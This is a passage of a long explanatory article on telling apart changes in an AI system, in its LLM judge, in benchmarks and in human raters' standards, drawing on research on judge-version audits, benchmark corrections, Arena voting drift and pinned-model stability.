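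While the judge stays the same, these bets are fair, and the expected amount of money stays at one pound. The probability that the money ever reaches k pounds is then at most 1/k, by Ville's inequality. An alarm set at £20 has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, so the team can check the money after every score and stop whenever it likes. For the assistant answers, Li had five rubrics and two directions, which makes ten bets. He allowed a total false-alarm rate of 10%, or 1% for each bet, so he set the alarm at £100. On both datasets, it sounded falsely in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

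The rule for combining the alarms uses a *guard window*, a waiting period of W answers:

- If neither alarm sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or no more than W answers after the main alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main alarm sounds and W more answers pass without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".

The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge can set off both alarms, and the main one sometimes sounds first.

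Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 answers, with a change at the 300th. In one test, a newer and more lenient Gemini model replaced the original judge. The method detected the replacement in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed the change to the system. That last result partly follows from the method's design, because the main alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge raises them.

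A stricter scoring prompt is a harder test, because it pushes the ordinary scores down. Li ran each dataset 60 times with only the judge changed and 60 times with the system made worse as well. On assistant answers, a guard window of 50 led the method to blame the system in 29 of the 120 runs. Widening it to 300 reduced this to 10, leaving 110 correct. On summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores further, all 120 were correct at the widest window. (Li's abstract gives this as 240 of 240, but his table contains only 120 such runs.)

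Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict even when both the judge and the system have changed, because the main alarm can't be trusted until the team has dealt with the judge. So 53 of the 110 successes came from runs in which the system had got worse, and the verdict didn't show this. A team that takes "judge" to mean the system is fine will miss these declines. After a "judge" verdict, the team should correct for the judge and then test the system again.

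The method also fails badly with too few anchors. In a test with 50 anchors, one re-scored after every 20 answers, and a guard window of 50, Li's rule misclassified artificial judge shifts of 0.25 as system changes in 48 of 60 cases on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The main alarm sounded too long before the anchor alarm. Scoring more ordinary answers makes the main alarm sound sooner and this mistake more likely, so a team that does so also needs to re-score anchors more often.

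Even with 200 anchors, catching the more lenient model took a median of 498 assistant answers, which would take the retailer five weeks to collect at 400 conversations a month. It could instead re-score all the anchors in an afternoon. If the difference between two scores for the same anchor has a standard deviation of 0.25, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 0.25 / √200, or about 0.05. A retailer that does this every month should divide its 5% false-alarm allowance by twelve, which raises the smallest detectable change to nearly 0.07. I expect most small teams to be better off with the monthly check, plus an extra one after any update they hear about.

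Li's evidence has important limits. He inserted every change into a replay of stored scores, and his version change was a switch between two named models rather than an update to a model that kept its name. The anchors also pool all topics, so they could easily miss a judge that had become stricter only about lost parcels. And the human labels have to remain valid. If the retailer's wishes have changed and someone has correctly updated the judge to follow them, the anchors will still raise an alarm.

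Another weakness of the anchor alarm is that it tracks only the average gap. In Li's data, the more lenient model raised scores for verbosity by 0.07 on average, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with the old judge's. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, but the two judges could also be ranking the answers quite differently.

### When the average hides the change

Zhang and Yang give a simple model of what can happen when a new version replaces an old one. A judge assesses an item x on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, weighs those assessments against each other, and converts the total into a score:

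s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the list of assessments, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and g converts the total to a score. A change in b shifts the *origin*, so the judge scores everything higher or lower but the ranking stays the same. A change in the balance of w changes the *order*. If the new judge gives novelty more weight, some proposals swap places. No table for converting old scores into new ones can reproduce that, because two proposals with the same old score may now get different new scores. When g flattens out, the judge loses *resolution* and gives nearly everything the same score.

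They compared three pairs of judges to see which of these happen in practice. They used judges whose weights anyone can download, so that nothing could change unannounced. The judges scored 48 anchors (12 sound, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary), then a larger pool of proposals. The table gives average shifts, measured in standard deviations. It also gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

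| New version | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | τ, old against new | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | Mainly origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 0.51 | Order |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | Resolution |

The Qwen result shows that newer judges are not always harsher. The Gemma result is more worrying for anyone who watches a monthly mean, because the average on the pool shifted only slightly even though the judge became 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. With a change like this, the retailer's average could hold steady while the scores for its worst conversations suddenly fell.

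Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its comments were still relevant and different for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. A manager who checked the judge by reading its comments would have missed the problem with its scores. Rewording the prompt made the scores vary somewhat more, and the same model used its scale normally on computer code. Because the results depend on both the prompt and the material, the retailer's anchors have to come from its own conversations, and the judge has to score them with the exact prompt it uses every day.

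Some disagreement between versions is noise. When Zhang and Yang had each judge score the pool twice, τ between the two passes was about 0.7 for both Qwen versions, so 0.61 between versions is only slightly worse. For the old Mistral version, τ between passes was just 0.34. This noise matters when interpreting the paper's finding that the new Mistral version changed 59% of the top-rated 30% of proposals. Most of the new scores are tied, so the selection depends heavily on how the software breaks ties. In a separate comparison in the paper, the change exceeded ordinary noise by only about 14 percentage points.

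Zhang and Yang turn these results into an audit of about 200 judge calls, which a team can run before it adopts a new version. It asks three questions in order:

1. Has the judge lost resolution? The sign is that more than half of its scores fall on one value, or that it separates sound from flawed anchors by less than 0.30 standard deviations. If so, withhold the new judge.
2. Has the order changed? The sign is that the versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself. If so, re-score the old items with the new judge, or keep the old one.
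3. Has only the origin moved? If more than 10% of the anchors land on the other side of the pass mark, calibrate, which means fitting a conversion from old scores to new.

They settled the thresholds after seeing data from the three pairs, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the verdicts changed, so they chose to calibrate. On 220 other proposals the shift was 0.73 and 33% of the verdicts changed, so the anchors had understated the problem. Calibration using the anchors reduced the share of changed verdicts to 19%, still more than half of what it had been. For two DeepSeek models the audit also led to calibration, for a shift of 0.42 towards leniency, but they didn't check the result on a larger set.

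The second question is too strict as written. Qwen's agreement of 0.61 is below both of its same-version figures, and on the anchors the GPT pair's agreement of 0.85 is below its same-version figures of 0.89 and 0.92. By that test both pairs should have been re-scored, yet Zhang and Yang treat both as cases for calibration. It seems more useful to ask what the scores are for. For Qwen, a conversion fitted to at least 40 typical proposals usually removed about three-quarters of the average gap, but even one fitted to the whole pool removed less than 8% of the variation between individual gaps. Calibration may therefore be good enough for a monthly mean, but not for deciding which conversations a manager should review.

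### Benchmarks that their publishers corrected

Public benchmarks change too, and here the publishers often explain exactly what they did. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports each model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR records passes and failures on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to them:

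p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The models and their results on the tasks had not changed.

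The slope, β, can greatly change the estimated horizon. Suppose a model clearly succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to test it on. If β is 1, the curve reaches 50% at 8 hours. If β is 0.8, it reaches 50% at 11.3 hours. This affects the strongest models most, because their horizons are close to the length of METR's longest tasks. The correction reduced earlier models' horizons by less, so it also made progress look slower. Comparing an old model's horizon calculated before the March correction with a new model's calculated after it would give the wrong trend.

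Other reasonable choices also have large effects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but leaving out METR's published tasks reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR suspects that this comes from a handful of tasks that suit the model, and Anthropic, its developer, said that it had not trained on them. In another trial, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks. The task collection also changes: METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

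FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed because many of its problems were faulty. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' rankings stayed similar but scores rose for all models.

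We would expect this if errors in the old answer key had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Removing questions can also raise a score. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and none of those 20 were removed, its score would rise from 40% to 47% without it solving anything new.

Changes to the FrontierMath harness could also affect scores. The harness lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens, forces it to submit an answer after 660,000 tokens, and gives the submitted code 30 seconds to run. Halving the token limit would probably turn some long but correct solutions into failures, and a team that saw only the final percentage would think the model had got worse. So before comparing two scores, we should check that they come from the same questions, scoring rule and harness.

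### Repairing the comparison

If a colleague tightened the scoring prompt by accident, the retailer can restore the old prompt and re-score the conversations the strict version judged. The choice is harder when the old judge no longer exists, or when the new one is better. A new judge can be more accurate and still make old and new scores impossible to compare. Of the six open judges that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 agreed best with human reviewers about which proposals were sound, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. It also reshuffled the rankings of its predecessor, Gemma 3, unevenly. Forcing it to match Gemma 3 would have lost the improved agreement with human reviewers.

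In that situation, the retailer should adopt the better judge and re-score the earlier months with it. This is usually affordable. Li's strong judge cost about 0.16 cents per call for short answers, so re-scoring six months of conversations, at 400 a month, would cost less than four dollars. Full support conversations are longer, but even at ten times the price, re-scoring them would cost less than an hour of an engineer's time. Re-scoring also avoids any assumption about how the old and new scales relate.

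Calibration is mainly for teams that kept old scores but not the transcripts behind them. Suppose the retailer finds that July's judge scores both good and bad anchors about 0.08 lower than January's did. It can add 0.08 to July's mean of 0.71, which gives 0.79 on January's scale and leaves a fall of 0.03 to investigate with the other tests. If the retailer needs a more complex conversion, it should fit one to a sample of ordinary conversations that covers the whole range of scores. Zhang and Yang's old Gemma judge scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so they could not use the anchors to compare the two scales outside that range. Applying the resulting conversion to other proposals made the average gap many times larger.

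If the judge has lost its resolution, calibration won't help. The retailer can return to the old judge, reword the prompt or try a different model, but it should audit whatever it chooses as if it were new. Giving the judge more background information is unlikely to help. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges the same facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely changed, and they could rule out an effect as large as 0.143 standard deviations.

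For a benchmark, the remedy depends on which part changed. The publisher can apply a new scoring rule or a corrected answer key to stored answers without rerunning any model. If the publisher rewrote the questions or changed the harness, it has to rerun the old models because their outputs might now differ. If it can't rerun a model because the provider has withdrawn it, the publisher should keep the old and new results in separate series.

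All of this is easier while the old judge is still available. When a provider announces a retirement date, the retailer should have the old and new judges score the same few hundred recent conversations and all the anchors, and store all the scores. It should not change the assistant or the rubric until this is done.

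## Checking whether human raters have become stricter or more lenient

People label the anchors used to detect changes in an AI judge, and their standards can also change. Suppose five of the retailer's support managers read a sample of conversations every month and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. They reject 12% in January and 20% in July. The assistant may have got worse, or the managers may now be rejecting replies they would have accepted in January.

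To check whether a manager has become stricter or more lenient since January, the retailer can only show her the conversations she marked then and see whether she gives them the same marks. It can't restore her earlier standards as it might restore an earlier version of an AI judge.

### Why people's standards move

Chen and colleagues draw on Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory (1964), which holds that people judge each new thing against a reference built up from all their experience of similar things. As that experience improves, the same thing seems worse. For example, a manager who uses a better assistant at home may start to find the retailer's assistant clumsy.

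Raters' standards can also shift when the mix of items changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about this or paid them to stay consistent. Judgements of threatening faces and unethical research proposals shifted in the same way. So if the assistant improves and terrible replies become rare, the managers may start to reject mediocre ones, and the rejection rate would then understate the improvement.

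Feedback can reverse this effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) cut the share of blue dots from a half to a tenth. Without feedback, people called more dots blue, as before. When told after each answer whether they were right, they called fewer dots blue. Correcting the managers after every mark could therefore make them drift in the opposite direction.

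Some criteria take shape only once grading starts. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine programmers graded a language model's attempts to pick out names from tweets, to build automatic checks. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they depended on which outputs people happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among experts and lay users, and raises the question of how much is a real change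 of standard and how much is a reaction to particular examples. The retailer can check for criteria drift by having the managers grade their first twenty conversations again at the end of the session.

Tiredness may also affect how strictly raters score, though it is hard to predict in which direction. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, cite one clinical exam in which examiners grew more lenient as they went on and another in which they grew stricter. In their own study, examiners scored recorded performances in between live students. On a scale from 6 to 27, the same recordings averaged 19.9 when scored early in the session and 18.6 when scored late. The exam's scores as a whole showed no such trend, so they would not have revealed the change.

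The previous item can also affect a score. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* reports that examiners mark borderline candidates lower after seeing good ones. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* also describes the opposite effect, where a good essay raises the next one's score. Yeates and colleagues found neither effect. Shuffling the conversations protects the retailer either way, because it stops one month's work from always coming first.

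Finally, a panel can become stricter without any of its members changing. If three managers would give the same conversation 8, 7 and 6 out of ten, the mean is 7. When the most lenient one leaves and her replacement gives it 5, the mean drops to 6. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, separates such differences by giving each rater a severity that can change over time. In simplified form, the chance of a high score depends on

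θ_j − β_rt,

where θ_j is the quality of performance j, and β_rt is the severity of rater r in period t. The model assumes that each rater's severity starts from its value in the previous period and moves by an amount typical of that rater. It can identify a manager who has drifted away from her colleagues, provided that they score some of the same conversations. But if all five become stricter while the assistant is also changing, they need to re-score some old conversations before anyone can tell the two changes apart.

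### A year of votes on unchanged models

Chen and colleagues had unusually good data to look for such a shift. They used 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024. Visitors to the site write their own prompts and can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Many of the models were dated versions or had published weights, so the same pairs competed for months without changing.

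The study describes a vote with a simple threshold model. The visitor sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a minimum standard r. The vote is "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

and otherwise the visitor prefers the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 4. With a standard of 5, the first answer wins. If the standard rises to 7, the visitor rejects both, although the first is still better. A rising standard should therefore produce more "both are bad" votes for the same pair.

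The threshold model alone isn't enough to predict what will happen to the ranking, because a higher standard also changes which contests still produce a winner, so Chen and colleagues rely on older research into comparative judgement. Raters don't need to remember a standard to choose between two answers side by side, so a drift in that standard should have little effect on their choice.

The votes fit both predictions. As the first section reported, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month within the same pair. Fourteen pairs met often in both years, and the share rose in every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. From January to August 2024, the "both are bad" share rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes (those that picked a winner) had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. Careless voting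 would have pushed the stronger model's share towards one half. That share did fall by several points in 2023, but there were far fewer votes that year, and they covered a small set of early models.

Turnover among voters could explain the rise if the early visitors were enthusiasts and the later ones were sceptics. Chen and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month. Comparing each voter with their own earlier votes, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month. When they compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this rests on just 11,642 votes.
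- They compared first votes. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad".

Turnover among voters would not by itself produce the first result. The second result suggests that newcomers had already become harder to please elsewhere. Voters were no harsher after a contest that included a strong model, so a comparison with what they had just seen is an unlikely cause.

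If raters have become harsher on all models, we should be able to use votes on some pairs to correct votes on others. Chen and colleagues took 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. In pairs that included these models, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and anyone tracking each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 had got worse. For each model, the researchers then estimated the monthly change using only pairs without that model, and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

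### What the votes cannot separate

These tests identify "voters" by network address. Many people in an office or university may share one address, so some of the change within a "voter" could come from turnover among those people. Someone who moves to a new address is counted as a newcomer, so some first votes may come from experienced visitors. Both tests still show harsher votes, but they separate adaptation from turnover less cleanly than their labels suggest.

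The prompts are a bigger problem, because visitors wrote new ones each time and the public log doesn't include the text. If people began asking harder questions, unchanged models would have given worse answers. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, length and seven tags for difficulty, but this only reduced the trend from 1.71 to 1.57 points. These controls explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair, and a tag such as "complex" can't show whether the complex questions of 2024 were harder than those of 2023. The flat ranking doesn't rule out harder prompts, since they could hurt both models equally. The correction using other pairs doesn't rule them out either, because it removes anything that affects all models. It is enough for checking whether one model has changed, but not for finding out why the votes got harsher.

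The trend was still 1.30 points a month for easy English prompts with no follow-up questions, so harder prompts probably don't explain most of the rise.

A fixed model can also run with different settings, such as a new limit on answer length. The study measured the length of each model's answers to detect such changes, and only 8 of the 40 models checked were clearly stable. For pairs of these stable models, "both are bad" votes rose more slowly, by 1.16 points a month, but they were also less common to begin with, so the proportional increase was about the same as in the full data.

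Even if the voters changed, their standard may not have risen. They may have read more carefully and noticed more faults, which would lower q_a and q_b and produce the same votes as a higher r. It is also uncertain what made voters harsher. The quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over these months, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would fit the data equally well.

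The retailer can separate closer reading from a higher standard if it knows which conversations contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws, and Lyu and colleagues used a standard measure that suits this purpose:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

For the retailer, H is the share of flawed conversations that the managers reject, F is the share of sound ones they reject, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A larger d′ means the managers are better at telling flawed conversations from sound ones. Suppose that in January they reject 70% of the flawed conversations and 20% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.4. If July's figures are 82% and 32%, d′ is still 1.4, so the managers have become stricter but no better at spotting mistakes. If July's figures are instead 82% and 20%, d′ is 1.8, because they are noticing more mistakes. In the dot experiments,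 d′ hardly changed, so people had changed which shades they called "blue" without getting better or worse at seeing colour.

### A repeated idea and a correction

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had raters score the same idea twice. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, about three weeks apart. An AI system had written six of the ideas, which were different in each round. The seventh was a control, an idea from a published paper close to the researcher's own field. The researchers did not know that the control would appear in both rounds.

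On a scale from 0 to 10, the control's average score rose by 0.44 points. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no real rise. The study tried eight ways of handling outliers, and the rise was significant in only one, which removed three people. With a standard error of about 0.28, the smallest detectable change was about 0.8 points. Detecting a true rise of 0.44 four times in five would take around 200 researchers.

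The study gives better evidence that individual ratings are unstable. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between the two rounds, was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. One person's score had to change by 4.4 points to stand out from ordinary inconsistency. So the retailer can conclude very little from a single manager lowering a conversation's score from 8 to 5.

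Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both rounds, and the scores they gave rose by only 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the questionnaire doesn't raise scores. The result also casts some doubt on the claim in their title, because a general drift towards leniency should have raised these scores too, but the group was too small to rule out a rise of 0.44 points.

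Between the rounds, the researchers' first ratings served to tune the AI system's choice of ideas. To find out whether the new choices were really better, the study used a *difference-in-differences* correction, which subtracts the change in the control from the change in everything else:

corrected gain = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

Here A is the average score of the AI ideas, C is the control's score, and the numbers mark the two rounds. The retailer could use the same formula after improving its assistant. Suppose the managers' average rating for new conversations rises from 6.2 in March to 6.6 in June, while their average rating for a fixed set of old conversations rises from 7.0 to 7.3. The corrected gain is (6.6 − 6.2) − (7.3 − 7.0) = 0.1, so most of the apparent improvement came from the managers rating more generously.

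In the study, scores for the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points. Subtracting the control's 0.44-point rise leaves a fall of about 0.15, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared. That conclusion is too strong. The interval around the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the true gain could be even larger than the original 0.29.

The correction is valid only if raters' standards shift by the same amount for the control as for everything else. It also adds the control's noise to the result. That noise is large with one control per person, and if the raters haven't drifted, the correction only makes the estimate worse. The retailer should use many old conversations as controls and report the result with and without the correction.

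### Making human ratings comparable

The most direct check is to have people rate frozen references alongside new work. In July, the retailer should mix January's conversations with the current ones and remove the dates. If the managers rejected 12% of the old conversations in January and reject 17% of them now, stricter marking accounts for about 5 points of the 8-point rise in rejections, and the remaining 3 need another explanation.

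This takes more conversations than one might expect. If the managers change their minds about 15% of the old conversations, in one direction or the other, then detecting a shift of 5 points needs

n = 2.8² × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 conversations,

or 94 for each manager. That many is sensible every six months but too much for every month. A large stock also lets the retailer rotate the conversations, so that managers are less likely to remember them. Saved conversations are a better reference than an old model that is still running, because the old model would be answering new questions.

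Paired comparisons avoid much of the problem. The retailer can show managers the old and new assistants' answers to the same question side by side, in random order, and ask which is better. A manager who has become stricter will usually still choose the same answer. The 2024 Arena votes support this. Zhang and colleagues' findings offer some support too, since they found no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities, though three weeks is a short time. Managers who begin to care more about tone than accuracy could still change which answer they choose.

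A comparison also can't show whether either answer is good enough to send to a customer. Chen and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between the answers and, separately, to say whether each is acceptable. If the managers prefer the old and new answers equally often but accept fewer of both than before, the new assistant is probably no worse than the old one. The managers may have become stricter, or the questions may have become harder.

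Every label should be stored with its date, the rater's name, the version of the instructions and its place in the session. Without dates, a team that trains a model on two years of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels will mix different standards without knowing it. Anchors can mix standards too. If the managers label fifty new anchors in July by a stricter standard and add them to January's, an unchanged AI judge will start to look too lenient. The retailer should have the managers relabel some of the January anchors in July too, and keep both sets of labels. The old labels provide a fixed standard for measuring drift, and the new ones show the current standard, which may reflect a real change in what the managers want.

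## Checking whether the system has changed

The retailer now knows how far its judge has moved, so it can test the assistant. It puts the same questions to January's assistant and to July's, and one judge scores both sets of answers. In the earlier notation, it compares

M(S₀, E₀, V₁) with M(S₁, E₀, V₁).

Only the system differs between the two, so neither harder questions nor a stricter judge can explain a gap.

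The test has to be large enough to detect the change in question. After correcting for the judge, the retailer still had a fall of 0.03 to explain. Its 196 frozen questions can reliably detect a fall of 0.05, but by the same formula, a fall of 0.03 requires about 545.

If both versions are still available, the retailer should alternate between them. *Auditing a Moving Target* had language models choose how much to invest in start-ups. One model's preference for founders from elite universities rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first and second halves of a single run. A team that tested the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon could easily mistake this for drift. If the old version is no longer available, the retailer will have to compare the new version's answers with the old version's stored ones.

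In a support conversation, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so the retailer can't just replay January's messages to July's assistant. It can show the new assistant a stored conversation up to some point and score only the next reply. This test is easy to run, but it may understate the change, because the stored text includes the old assistant's replies and models tend to continue patterns in their context. Alternatively, another language model can play the customer. Its messages can respond to the new assistant's replies, but the retailer then has to freeze that model too.

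If the gap is real, the retailer can restore one part at a time, running July's assistant first with January's instructions, then with January's memory. If restoring a part closes the gap, that part is probably the cause. The retailer should run these tests in every setting that customers encounter, because the assistant's reasoning can hide drift.

### A difference is not always a decline

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse and took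 these results as proof, but the paper also started an argument about what it had measured.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that formatting and the choice of test questions explained much of the apparent decline. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran each reply exactly as it came, so even correct code failed. In the mathematics test, every number was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. GPT-4 had largely switched from answering "prime" to answering "not prime". The reply didn't explain the whole decline, because a revised version of the original paper that included composite numbers still reported a fall from 84% to 51%.

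The formatting change caused problems for anyone whose software ran the replies unedited, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The retailer should likewise read a sample of the changed answers before calling them worse, and its frozen questions should include refunds the assistant ought to refuse as well as ones it ought to grant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that the 2023 comparison used explicitly different versions. It therefore showed how two releases differed, but couldn't show whether a model had changed under a fixed name.

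### How training moves a model

After initial training on large amounts of text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and then preference optimisation, where it learns to favour the answer that people or another model preferred out of two. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) traced how each stage changes the opinions a model expresses. The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, saved copies during training, and asked the copies 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers agreed with 92 of the 100 classifications they checked.

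Supervised fine-tuning changed the models most, and did so early. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and had essentially reached that level after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca instead, a collection of machine-written instructions, it became hardly more likely to give a neutral answer but 15 points more likely to give a supportive one.

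Preference optimisation usually changed the model's values less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that in standard datasets the preferred and rejected answers express much the same values, so training on them does little to shift the model's own. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference optimisation could shift the model too. Even with a standard dataset, though, one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

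The Alpaca result matters to companies that fine-tune because the model's stated views on immigration changed even though the training examples were mostly everyday tasks. If the retailer trains its assistant on past transcripts, it should also test subjects that the transcripts rarely mention. It should also test a copy saved early in training, since it may be able to stop before paying for the rest. The study measured what fairly small models said, so it can't show how far training would change what an assistant does with refunds.

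### The same name a year later

A retailer that rents its model doesn't see the provider's training, but it can often ask for a pinned version, a dated name that should always refer to the same model. *Auditing a Moving Target* tested whether one such name, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, still gave the same results after a year. The model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied across 216 combinations. The study ran each combination 25 times. The first run was in September 2025 and the second in September 2026, with exactly the same prompts. A third run five weeks later served as a rough null test.

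The study measured nine effects of the founder's background. Together, they changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and five weeks later it was 0.38. An advantage for founders with French names fell from 0.30 to zero. But in a stricter test, which allowed for the study having only 36 founder names, none of the nine changes was significant on its own. For three effects, the change over a year was less than twice the change over five weeks. The evidence that the model's behaviour changed is therefore good, but the evidence about which parts of it changed is much weaker. The average investment fell by only 4.7%, so a team that watched only the average might have missed most of this.

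Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what changed while the model name stayed the same. The company says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model, but no document shows that one happened between the two runs. The 2025 responses also don't record which model produced them.

The study reviewed documents from six companies and found no contract that guarantees a stable model. Anthropic makes the firmest promise about pinned versions, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

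Pinned versions also disappear. Of the four models in the first run, only GPT-4.1 was available a year later under the same name and by the same route. Stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. In the two cases the study could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice, although both had promised six in their policies, with OpenAI's allowing an exception for safety or compliance reasons. A provider may also keep the old name but send requests for it to a new model. Google did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash in October 2026 and announced it in a changelog, so a customer who looked only at the model's replies would have missed the announcement.

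When a new model replaces an old one, it needs a broader test than the one the old model passed. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities only 7 percentage points more often than other founders, but when it did fund them, it gave them about €30,400 more. Its successor narrowed the gap in amounts to €9,400 but widened the gap in funding rates to 33 points, so a test of amounts alone would have shown an improvement.

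### Faults in the serving software

Serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines and delivers its answers, can fail while the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently worsened answers from its Claude models between August and early September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected poorer responses too often. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

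The three Claude bugs were hard to recognise because they didn't affect every user. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that they first looked like normal variation in a service that runs on three hardware platforms. According to Anthropic's incident notice, quoted by Willison in *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, with a greater impact from 29 August.

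A monthly mean is a poor way to find a fault like this. Suppose a bug takes 0.5 off the score of 2% of the retailer's conversations. The mean falls by 0.01, and detecting that would take about 4,900 frozen questions. Counting very bad answers works better. If one answer in 500 normally scores below 0.3, a test of 545 questions should contain about one such answer without the bug and about twelve with it. The retailer should also spread the test over different days and hours, because a fault may affect only some servers, and a test that always runs at the same time may miss them.

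### Watching a single token from outside

Running hundreds of questions several times a day gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method for signaling that a model has changed costs much less.

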